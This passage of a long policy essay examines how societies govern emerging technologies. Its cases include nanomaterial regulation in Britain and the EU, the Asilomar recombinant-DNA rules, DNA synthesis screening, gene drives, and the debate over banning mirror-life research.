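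He thinks a technology that would transform society is different, because it would also change the people who live with it, and nobody today can know what they will value. In his view, a scenario about their lives is therefore not even weak knowledge of the future, and judging the technology on their behalf is paternalistic.

Nordmann sees two dangers in trying anyway. The first is an illusion of control. Technologies develop through a mixture of intentions, accidents and politics, but assessors who write scenarios and look for the right moment to intervene encourage the belief that someone can steer the process. The second is that people overlook what is already happening. His example is fracking, an old technique for extracting oil and gas from rock, which he says surprised policymakers because they expected the newest science to determine the future supply of energy.

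He would have assessors study the history of technology instead. To judge whether drugs can be aimed at particular cells, for example, they would look at what became of earlier promises to design drugs rationally. They could still discuss an imagined world, as long as they treated it as a proposal that people might like or dislike. They should also follow the consequences of new technologies as they appear.

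Guston replied that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help perpetuate present injustices. Other defenders said Nordmann had misunderstood the purpose of scenarios. Marianne Boenink, a Dutch philosopher, argued that, contrary to Nordmann's fear, people who compare several futures in a carefully run exercise learn that none of them is fixed.

Urueña develops this reply by separating four uses of the future: predicting it, planning a route to a chosen goal, exploring several possibilities, and examining existing visions to see who promotes them and why. He thinks Nordmann's objections apply mainly to prediction, which supporters of anticipatory governance also reject. Planning carries some of the same risk if people treat the goal as fixed. Examining visions carries the least, and Nordmann himself recommends it. Urueña concedes that any exercise about the future can draw attention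 away from the present if run badly.

The fracking example shows that experts overlooked an old technique, but not that they did so because they were thinking about the future. A scenario exercise that included existing technologies might have identified the technique. Nordmann's line between the familiar world and a transformed one is also hard to draw. An engineered epidemic would be new, but it would resemble natural ones enough for hospitals to prepare for it.

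His opponents cannot check a scenario against events if nobody intends it to come true, so they can only test whether it improves decisions. The evidence that scenarios do this comes from one diagnostics laboratory and a few smaller cases, and Urueña notes that organisers often monitor the effects of foresight poorly. Organisers could easily measure the illusion of control by asking participants before and after an exercise how confident they are about what will happen, much as the citizens' forum used two questionnaires.

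### When embedded assessment changed decisions

The successful cases all began with access, which the visitors often earned by learning the science. One of Fisher's students, a political scientist, became so good at copying DNA that geneticists admired her technique, and she could then ask more searching questions. Another took a graduate physics course from the director of the laboratory she was studying. But access lasts only as long as the host allows it. When Viseu asked to see the grant proposal that had created her job, both the facility and the National Science Foundation refused. Companies can be even harder to enter, and participants at the 2011 workshop were unsure how readily they would grant access.

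Timing also mattered, because the centre worked with people who still had decisions to make. The diagnostics researchers were still designing their device, and the detergent researcher was choosing his next experiment. The centre also worked with the city of Phoenix while its planners were drafting a long-term plan required by state law. The centre's staff and students prepared scenarios and helped with seven public events, which drew between 10 and 120 people each. The citizens' forum may have been just as thoughtful, but no decision-maker was waiting for its conclusions.

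None of the embedded researchers had a say over a laboratory's money, which probably explains why the changes were so small. A scientist will put on a lab coat or try another experiment if the idea seems sensible, but will be less willing to abandon a project that pays the staff, and there is no report that any laboratory did so. Guston saw the need for stronger incentives. He compared the problem with the commercialisation of university research, which spread after Congress let universities profit from patents in 1980, but he had not identified an equivalent reward for anticipation. A funder could create one by requiring laboratories to answer an assessor's concerns before it renews their grants.

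The case for independence comes mostly from the failures. Viseu wants teams instead of lone researchers, funding the host does not control, freedom to choose their own questions, and evaluation by other social scientists. She would build on the Human Genome Project's ethics programme, which took its budget from the project but awarded its own grants. She warns that even that programme was not independent enough to question the project itself.

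Independent assessors can also find it harder to get access, because a laboratory has little reason to admit critics it does not employ. A funder is well placed to solve this problem because it can pay the assessors separately and make their access a condition of the laboratory's grant.

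## Making rules before the evidence is complete: nanomaterials and DNA synthesis

Governments can require changes that a social scientist in a laboratory can only suggest, but they usually have to choose rules for a new technology before anyone has measured the danger. British ministers faced this problem with nanoparticles in 2004, as American biologists and their funders had with gene splicing thirty years earlier.

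### What Britain did with the 2004 advice

A working group of the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had very few studies of manufactured nanoparticles, so it reasoned from two familiar hazards, urban air pollution and asbestos. It concluded that at least some nanoparticles would be more toxic, gram for gram, than larger particles of the same chemical, because they have more surface on which reactions can happen. The group was concerned almost entirely with loose particles and tubes, since those fixed inside a solid product seemed unlikely to escape.

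The group made 21 recommendations. Ministers replied in early 2005 and promised reviews of progress in 2007 and 2010, according to a statement to the House of Lords (2005). Jones, the British physicist who had criticised Drexler's designs, called the reply a missed opportunity in Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*. The Council for Science and Technology, the government's top scientific advisers, published the first review, *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007), which gives the fullest account of what ministers had done.

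The academies wanted regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, so that a company would have to test it even if larger grains had been on sale for decades. But under REACH, the general chemicals law that the European Union adopted in December 2006, most nanomaterials counted as the same substance as the bulk material. Companies had to register a chemical only if they made or imported at least a tonne of it a year.

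Weight limits work poorly for nanoparticles. The surface area of a given mass of round particles is inversely proportional to their diameter, so one kilogram of 10-nanometre particles has as much surface as a tonne of 10-micrometre grains. If harm depends on surface area, a one-tonne threshold for the larger grains is equivalent to a one-kilogram threshold for the nanoparticles. Thomas Swan, a chemical company in County Durham, was making kilograms of carbon nanotubes a year.

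The academies asked factories and laboratories to treat loose nanoparticles as hazardous waste, and called for a ban on using them to clean up polluted soil and water until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The government relied on persuasion, which worked fairly well in Britain. By 2007 the Environment Agency knew of no clean-up there that had released nanoparticles, and the company Thomas Swan was keeping its nanotube waste in secure storage until officials gave it disposal instructions. But other countries were using loose nanoparticles in clean-ups. Andrew Maynard, an adviser to a nanotechnology project in Washington, pointed out in the Responsible Nano Forum's 2009 collection that this was happening at 45 sites around the world.

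The council also saw a drawback to waiting. Nanoscale iron can break down some persistent pollutants in soil, but if nobody funded the research, Britain would never learn whether the iron was safe to use.

Ingredient lists were supposed to show when a manufacturer had added nanoparticles. Five years later, David Santillo of Greenpeace reviewed the recommendations for the Forum and answered this one with "IF ONLY!" Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as nanotechnology. Samsung advertised a "Silver Nano" washing machine, but Britain's workplace safety regulator decided that the machine did not involve nanotechnology because it released silver ions, which are single charged atoms.

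The academies proposed a toxicology research centre costing £5–6 million a year for ten years. The government never set one up, and spent about £3 million over five years on toxicology and on health and environmental effects, roughly a tenth of the proposed rate. Over a similar period, one research council was awarding £40 million a year in nanotechnology grants. The council blamed the way research was funded more than any single department. Officials had identified 19 research priorities, but the group that chose them had no money to award and had to hope that scientists would apply to study them.

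Anthony Seaton, a doctor who had served on the working group, thought it had asked for too much money. He wrote in the Forum's collection that a committee on one subject always wants more money for it, and that a medical funder comparing nanoparticles with pandemics or alcohol would have ranked nanoparticles low. This is a good argument against the size of the request, but it doesn't excuse ministers who had promised "an immediate programme of research" and then paid for very little.

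The 2007 review took place on time and was frank, but it was less independent than the academies had intended because Mark Welland, a member of the original working group, was helping to judge the response to its work. The second review was due in 2010, the year the government changed. That July, in the House of Lords debate *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010), a minister said the new government was still deciding how far to continue the strategy its predecessor had published in March.

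Britain did best at the parts of the advice that needed meetings and expertise, and worst at the parts that required new money or a change in the law. It chaired the international committee on nanotechnology standards, and its workplace safety regulator studied exposure, fire risk and how to measure particles. It contributed £643,000 to two European safety projects worth £35.3 million, whose findings all the participants shared.

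### The call for a moratorium

By January 2003, the Canadian campaigners ETC Group were calling on governments to take a much stronger step and halt commercial production of new nanomaterials while the world evaluated their health, environmental and social effects. No government agreed. Greenpeace and the Soil Association, which certifies organic food in Britain, later told the 2007 review that a moratorium was a necessary part of precaution.

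The Council for Science and Technology accepted half of their argument. It thought a government should take precautions when there is a plausible way for harm to occur and the risk is too uncertain to estimate, and it agreed that nanomaterials met both conditions. But it thought only "global or irreversible effects" would justify a halt, and it saw no serious reason to expect them. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution reached a similar view in November 2008. It reported that it had looked hard for evidence of harm and found none, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Urgent need for new testing and regulation for nanoparticles, says Royal Commission* (2008). It also warned that new materials were reaching the market faster than regulators could test them.

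A moratorium on nanomaterials would have been too broad, because the materials have little in common except their size and many pose no new risk. The campaigners had a stronger case against the government's milder form of precaution. As the council itself wrote, that approach made sense only alongside a substantial research programme, and there wasn't one.

### Asking companies to volunteer

Regulators could not write detailed rules without knowing which materials companies were making, so they began by asking. Britain's environment department said there was very little evidence for judging the risks or whether existing controls covered them (Defra, 2006). Its consultation on a voluntary reporting scheme drew 37 replies, more than the number who later took part. The scheme opened in September 2006, and three organisations submitted data in the first quarter. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report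 on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) recorded a total of nine by May 2008, with none in the latest quarter. The scheme closed that September with eleven, nine from industry and two from universities (CSEP Library, 2009).

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its own scheme in January 2008, after two and a half years of preparation. In the basic part, the EPA asked companies for information they already had, and in a more demanding part, it asked them to help pay for new tests. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) lists 29 companies or trade associations in the basic part by December, covering 123 materials, and four companies in the more demanding part. The agency had approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly, so the low numbers probably weren't due to companies not knowing about the scheme.

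How much of the industry this covered depends on whether one counts chemicals or individual materials. The EPA used public databases to identify 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Participants had reported 28 of them, and only 15 as commercial products. But one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes, and the Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) put coverage at less than 10 percent of more than 1,000 materials. The submissions contained relatively little about health or the environment. The EPA nevertheless considered the scheme a success so far, which is hard to reconcile with the criteria its own advisers had proposed in 2005, including the participation rate and the quality of the information.

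Companies had sensible reasons not to join. A firm that reported its materials had to do the paperwork and risk exposing a trade secret, which might be a small company's only major asset. British companies worried that rivals could obtain their data under the Freedom of Information Act. Everyone, meanwhile, shared the benefit of a better-informed regulator. In 2006 the Royal Society and its partner academy had advised the government to make the British scheme compulsory if few firms joined. Even that threat gave a single firm little reason to act, since one more submission would hardly have changed the outcome.

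### Binding rules

Denison (2009) wrote in *Nano reporting goes mandatory* that by February 2009 other governments had watched both schemes and decided to make reporting compulsory. France went furthest. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial there in a year has had to declare it. The first year produced more than 3,000 declarations. Comparing this with Britain's eleven is a little unfair, because several firms in a supply chain may declare the same material and the French definition includes old industrial powders such as carbon black. Even so, compulsion must explain much of such a large difference. In 2017 the EPA used its legal powers to require a one-time report from American manufacturers.

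The European Union adopted much of what the academies had recommended. Cosmetics companies have had to print "(nano)" after the names of nanoscale ingredients since July 2013, and food companies since December 2014. An amendment to REACH has required separate safety information on nanoscale forms of a registered chemical since January 2020, though the one-tonne threshold remained. These changes took effect roughly nine, ten and fifteen years after the recommendations.

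The legal duty to label did not guarantee compliance. In early 2018, French consumer-protection inspectors reported that about four in ten of the food products they tested contained nanoparticles not listed on the label. Inspectors need an electron microscope to detect the particles, and manufacturers can dispute whether enough of the particles in a powder are small enough for it to count as a nanomaterial.

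Lawyers at Cardiff University made a related point in the Forum's collection. Official reviewers repeatedly found that existing laws covered nanomaterials, but they seldom asked whether those laws would protect anyone. A law can cover nanotubes and still be useless if it relies on a test designed for larger particles.

### The nanotube study

The strongest new evidence of the period came from a 2008 experiment by Craig Poland and his colleagues in Edinburgh. The danger of asbestos depends largely on shape. Immune cells can swallow and remove short fibres but not long ones, which stay in the lining around the lungs and can cause cancer decades later. The researchers injected mice with long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long or short asbestos fibres, or plain carbon particles. They chose the abdomen because it has the same kind of lining. Within a week the long nanotubes, but not the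 short or tangled ones, had caused inflammation and scar-like lumps similar to those from long asbestos.

This was good evidence that long nanotubes are dangerous once they reach the lining. The experiment did not test whether nanotubes inhaled by workers would get there, and it was far too short to show whether nanotubes cause cancer.

The 2004 report helped bring about the study. Ken Donaldson, who led the Edinburgh group, said that Seaton's passage on asbestos had given his team its question, and Seaton became one of the study's authors. They belonged to a loose network of researchers that had formed without dedicated funding. So the report influenced toxicology even though the government had not built the centre.

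It is harder to show that the study changed the law. In October 2008, five months after the study appeared, the European Commission ended an exemption from registration for carbon and graphite, citing their nanoscale forms. That same month, the EPA told manufacturers that carbon nanotubes might count as new chemicals, distinct from graphite. The timing suggests a connection, but REACH had already required the Commission to review its exemptions by that summer. In 2009, according to Santillo, European officials and companies were still arguing over whether some nanotubes were merely rolled-up graphite.

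Advice to employers changed more quickly than legislation. Britain's safety regulator issued guidance specifically on nanotubes in March 2009, and in 2013 the American agency for workplace safety research recommended a limit of one microgram per cubic metre of workplace air. The abdominal experiment seems to have made nanotubes an urgent subject, but the American limit was based on other work, mainly studies of inflammation and scarring in animals' lungs.

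### From a pause to graded containment

Biologists introduced rules much faster in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They worried, for example, that a common bacterium might acquire resistance to antibiotics or genes from a tumour virus. Other laboratories largely complied.

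About 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar the following February to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology research, turned the plan into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

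The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A scientist could make up for less of one with more of the other. To clone random pieces of monkey DNA, for instance, a laboratory needed either the highest physical level with a weakened strain, or the next level down with a strain that tests had proved still safer. Harmless combinations of DNA needed little more than good laboratory practice.

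The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Supporters could call this a success because the rules loosened as evidence came in, while critics could say the original rules were too strict and delayed useful research for several years. They may both be right. The pause was reasonable given what people knew in 1974, and it did little harm because it was short.

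The organisers of Asilomar limited the meeting to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly beginning to apply the new methods to weapons. A fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 reopened both subjects. Private companies could choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines. Almost nobody at the original meeting represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

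Those people soon demanded a say. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing the evening the NIH announced its guidelines. The city, home to Harvard and MIT, threatened a complete ban unless a review board agreed on rules. The board met in public twice a week that autumn while scientists explained their plans to non-specialists. In February 1977 the city passed a law that added a biohazards committee and regular inspections to the federal requirements. Several other university towns wrote their own rules.

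According to the essay, self-policing by scientists is never enough, and Asilomar was a small part of a longer public process. The essay is right about the limits of the guidelines, which lacked inspections and did not cover industry, but it probably underrates how much the scientists contributed. Without the pause and the four levels of containment, the Cambridge board would have had no working system to examine and extend. The essay also links the ordinance to the city's later success in biotechnology. Clear rules may well have reassured investors, but Cambridge had other advantages, including Harvard and MIT.

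In 1939 Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers and concluded that the subject had military importance. Berg's pause on recombinant DNA experiments did not reveal a secret in this way, because it was public and did not restrict information.

### Screening orders for DNA

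A company that makes DNA to order has a chance to check what it is making and for whom. In general terms, screening works like this:

1. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. The company checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible use for the DNA.
3. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer for more information.
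4. The company fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record.

The expensive part of screening DNA orders is having a specialist review the ones that software flags. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one order in 100,000 is malicious, and the software flags it along with 1 percent of the harmless orders. A specialist then has to review about 1,000 orders, all but one of them harmless. If each review costs $100, screening adds about $1 to the average order. That is 1 percent of a $100 order but 10 percent of a $10 one, so as DNA gets cheaper, screening adds a larger share to the price and puts careful companies at a greater disadvantage against careless ones.

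The industry organised itself before governments acted. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure. Its members have estimated that they hold about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance that resembled the companies' practice. In 2023 it extended the guidance to more kinds of genetic material and to makers of machines that let customers synthesise DNA in their own laboratories.

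The White House then tried to attach a condition to research money, much as the NIH had in 1976. It published a framework in April 2024 that would require scientists with federal funding, from the spring of 2025, to buy only from suppliers who declared that they screened orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to add ways to enforce it. By the end of 2025 the office had published no replacement, and no federal law placed a general duty on American companies to screen their orders, though separate laws on dangerous pathogens and exports still applied. Britain had issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before it becomes binding.

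The United States had therefore gone sixteen years after the first industry agreement without a general legal requirement to screen DNA orders. Voluntary screening has still worked much better than the reporting schemes for nanomaterials. DNA companies are few, they know each other, and any of them would suffer if a customer used its product in an attack. Nanomaterials firms had far less to gain from reporting to the EPA.

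### Which early rules lasted

| Instrument | Coverage | Enforcement | Main cost | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on nanomaterials (proposed) | All new nanomaterials | None; no government adopted it | Loss of harmless products along with risky ones | Hard to end without paid research |
| Voluntary reporting | 11 submissions in Britain; 29 companies or associations in the US | None | Paperwork and possible loss of trade secrets | Easy |
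| European labels | Cosmetics and food, among other products | National inspectors test products | Testing and relabelling | Slow |
| European registration | Chemicals above one tonne a year | No registration, no sale | Safety tests | Slow; 13 years to add nanoscale forms |
| NIH guidelines | Laboratories with NIH funding | Loss of grants | Special facilities and delay | Fairly easy; first relaxed after about two and a half years |
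| Cambridge ordinance | Every laboratory in one city | Inspections under city law | Months of public meetings | Fairly easy |
| DNA screening | Companies that choose to screen | Mainly reputation, as of 2025 | Specialists' time | Easy to update the databases |

The rules that changed behaviour most were usually enforced by bodies that already controlled something people needed. The NIH controlled grants, and Cambridge controlled whether a laboratory could operate in the city, whereas Britain's nanotechnology officials could only make requests. The food labels show that legal power is not enough, because inspectors must also be able to detect violations at a reasonable cost. It is much easier to check whether a laboratory has an airlock than whether a sweet contains particles smaller than 100 nanometres.

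The reward for complying also mattered. After the pause, biologists wanted to go back to work, and those who met the required containment level could. ETC Group's moratorium offered manufacturers no such route, because it would have ended only after a worldwide evaluation that nobody had agreed to fund. A regulator who wants a restriction to be temporary should say at the start which results would lift it and fund the experiments.

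Early rules may also be easier to loosen than to tighten. The NIH started with strict guidelines and first relaxed them about two and a half years later, with the support of most of the scientists they affected. European regulators began by treating most nanomaterials like ordinary chemicals and took thirteen years to ask for more. By then they faced companies with products on the market. These are only two cases, and the biologists were lucky that the evidence turned out to be reassuring. But the difference is what we would expect from the Collingridge dilemma, and it favours starting with strict rules when few people are doing the work, the possible harm is severe, and a funder or regulator has both the authority and the incentive to relax the rules later.

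## Steering research before a capability exists: gene drives and mirror life

When biologists agreed to pause gene splicing in 1974, they already knew how to do it. Two later groups warned of risks at an earlier stage of research. In 2014 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist then at Harvard, and three colleagues described the risks of a new kind of gene drive before they had built one. Ten years later he and 37 other scientists warned against mirror life, which nobody can yet make.

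### Publishing the risks of gene drives first

An animal normally passes each of its gene copies to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that nearly all the offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population even if it slightly harms the animals that carry it. It does this by copying itself:

1. A carrier mates with an ordinary animal, and their offspring get one chromosome with the drive and one without.
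2. In the offspring's reproductive cells, the drive produces an enzyme that cuts the ordinary chromosome at the matching place.
3. The cell repairs the cut by using the other chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across.
4. Almost every egg or sperm now carries the drive.

Suppose that the copying works 99 percent of the time, that the drive does not harm the animals carrying it, and that they mate at random. If a share *q* of chromosomes carries the drive in one generation, the share in the next is *q* + 0.99*q*(1 − *q*). Starting from 1 percent, the drive reaches about 8 percent after three generations, 46 percent after six and 99 percent after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay near 1 percent.

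The British biologist Austin Burt had proposed drives of this kind in 2003, but the natural enzymes he had in mind were hard to aim at a chosen gene. The editing tool CRISPR removed that obstacle. In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014) explained what CRISPR drives could probably do, such as stopping insects from spreading disease, and where they would fall short. They published early because a drive released in one country would almost certainly cross borders, and they wanted each use to be discussed publicly first. Their proposed safeguards included a second drive that could overwrite the first, though some of the engineered DNA would remain in the population. Three of the four researchers had filed for a patent, so they had a stake in the method's success.

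Laboratories soon built what the paper described. Esvelt's group started with yeast and divided the drive into two parts so that it could not spread by itself if it escaped. *RNA-guided gene drives can efficiently bias inheritance in wild yeast* (DiCarlo, Chavez and colleagues, 2015) reported that the drive copied itself more than 99 percent of the time. The same year, two biologists in San Diego reported a self-spreading genetic change in fruit flies that they had contained mainly with physical barriers. They then joined Esvelt and others in recommending that laboratories combine several kinds of containment.

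Funders also responded. In 2017 DARPA announced $65 million for work that included ways to limit and reverse gene drives. That December a group of funders including the Gates Foundation published shared principles for the gene drive research they supported. In 2018 a London team used a gene drive to wipe out caged populations of a malaria mosquito, but by the end of 2025 nobody had reported releasing an engineered drive into the wild.

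The early warning probably improved laboratory practice, since Esvelt's group had safeguards ready when others needed them. It did not stop anyone from building a drive, and it wasn't meant to. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so there was a strong case for continuing the research carefully.

### What a mirror organism might do

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would have the reversed form of each of these molecules. By itself it would work just as an ordinary bacterium does, but other organisms might be unable to recognise, attack or digest it.

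Adamala and colleagues, the 38 scientists who issued the warning, describe two linked dangers. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally removes them. If the immune system failed to respond to a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might multiply until it killed its host, whether a person, an animal or a plant. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not control it, so it might persist in the environment and keep infecting new hosts. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

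They did not think containment would solve the problem. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, as Drexler had proposed for replicators in 1986. But the bacterium might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and anyone who obtained it could remove the safeguard. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

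### From an early warning to a reversal

Chemists at Purdue University gave the first warning about mirror life in 1992, in reply to a team that had reported the first mirror-image protein that year. They wrote that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, and that anyone hoping to make them should "consider these matters in detail before getting started", but hardly anyone did. In Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Stanford microbiologist David Relman says the threat was almost entirely theoretical twenty years ago.

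In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, remembers that everybody thought the idea was cool. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded about $4 million that year to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

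Glass says that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the meeting, and the ethicists there could not have been expected to know how immune cells recognise bacteria. Chemists and cell builders also knew little about each other's progress. Placing ethicists among scientists, as nanotechnology programmes had done, does little to help if nobody present knows the science that would reveal the danger.

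Open Philanthropy had been studying catastrophic biological risks, and that same year it began funding Esvelt, by then at MIT, to examine biosecurity questions that included mirror life. Esvelt grew worried and took his concerns to Relman in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him.

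By early 2024 the growing group was asking specialists to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, saw no problem at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that immune cells must detect an invader before the body makes antibodies. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, changed her mind too. Glass said he felt ill when he realised where twenty years of his work might lead.

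The group briefed governments, funders and the United Nations before publishing its warning and a 299-page technical report in December 2024. Each specialist had to look for a flaw in a specific chain of reasoning, which was a better method than asking a committee for general impressions. But the warning's 38 signatures don't show how widely other scientists agreed, because those who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign.

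### How strong is the evidence?

The prediction about viruses is the most certain. Viruses that infect bacteria must attach to their host and use its machinery. Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group, as "100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist these viruses. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

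Immune evasion is harder to establish. Szostak expects mirror bacteria to escape the immune system completely or almost completely, while the joint paper says only that they would probably evade many of its mechanisms. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibody production. These results support the concern, but a bacterium has many more components than a single protein, and an immune system might recognise some of them. Critics point out that sugars called glycans already exist in both mirror forms, including in pathogens, and that immune systems can recognise both.

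Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive well, and told Scientific American that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would have more trouble finding some nutrients, but think that freedom from predators might make up for it, though nobody can measure the net effect without releasing the bacteria.

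According to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. A sceptic could reasonably ask people raising an alarm to describe a mechanism that specialists can check. The group has done so, and outside specialists have checked it. The evidence justifies not making a mirror bacterium, provided that little is lost by abstaining, even though it does not justify confidence that one would kill most life.

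### Ten to thirty years

Most estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away. The joint paper put it at least a decade away. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, says only that it is far beyond present science. Chemists can make mirror versions of some large molecules but not of the complex structures a cell needs, and biologists have not yet built even an ordinary cell from nonliving parts.

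These estimates don't include probabilities, so they will be as hard to score as many of the old nanotechnology forecasts. They also depend heavily on how much effort people make. Ireland's *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) estimates that creating mirror life would take 10 to 30 years if researchers were still trying, and reports no group known to be trying now. Cuéllar and colleagues think that spending $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, could bring the date forward. The danger could therefore be put off for decades or arrive sooner than expected, depending on future decisions about whether to pursue and fund the work.

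### Meetings, refusals and calls for a moratorium

In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA meeting. Participants signed a statement that mirror life "should not be created" unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur hosted a meeting in Paris later that year, and scientists met in Manchester in September to discuss where to set limits on research.

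A workshop in Washington that October drew more than 125 people, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The organisers gave time to sceptics. CSPO, a policy centre at Arizona State University, listed a panel on avoiding both hype and standards that "outpace the evidence", with Ellington among the speakers. The moderator was Kathleen Vogel, who had studied the hands-on skill needed to make synthetic poliovirus.

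Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which can only advise, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted one immediately. He considered a moratorium limited to research that leads directly to a mirror organism a simple request.

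Governments and international bodies became more involved in 2026:

- In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of a self-replicating organism as extraordinarily high. The board proposed a global forum to define red lines.
- By July an American nonprofit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had jointly affirmed that nobody should ever create mirror organisms, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). The British government had promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks.
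- The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, convened a group to write policy recommendations. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* names the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute among its four leaders.
- The National University of Singapore planned an international meeting for the autumn, to bring together the latest research and the continuing discussions about limits.
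- In November Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life.

Detection would help inspectors and might give early warning of a release, but it would be much less useful for stopping an organism that had already spread.

The joint statement with the Chinese association is the most encouraging item, because China is one of the countries best able to do the work and a norm would be weaker without it. But it came from two nongovernmental organisations and binds neither government.

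### RAND's case against waiting for evidence

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND (July 2026), argues that the usual advice for a young technology, to watch it and adjust the rules as evidence comes in, would provide little protection against mirror life. Officials would have few reliable signs that somebody was about to create it. Containment and defence might also become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded, in which case a government that reacted to that success would be too late.

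Regulators who tighten rules only after a clear warning will prevent few disasters if warnings are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that they act in time after half of the warnings. They would prevent 45 percent of disasters if nine in ten gave a warning, but only 5 percent if one in ten did. Nuclear engineers could learn from many small failures, but a mirror organism might cause no small accidents before a very large one.

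Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. A mirror bacterium would be dangerous whoever made it, so matching a rival's programme would only create a second source of danger. They advise engaging China early and conducting research openly, because secrecy would probably fail and would make other countries suspicious. At the same time, they would start slow measures such as treaties and laws. They would fund some defences, but only as a limited backup.

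This argument is convincing for the final step but weaker for the research leading up to it. A complete mirror genome would be a clear sign of progress, at least if the laboratory that made it published the result. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that people who think it is too early for rules should say which signs they are waiting for and who is responsible for watching. A firm ban can also allow some flexibility. Adamala and colleagues want governments to review the controls regularly as scientists find new routes to the organism, while continuing to forbid the organism itself.

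At a debate in Geneva in June 2026, Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Swiss foundation that studies emerging science, favoured clear, narrow red lines over broad frameworks meant to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A ban on creating mirror organisms is narrow enough to be such a red line, but a ban on mirror-image chemistry would be too broad.

### Worries about the restraint itself

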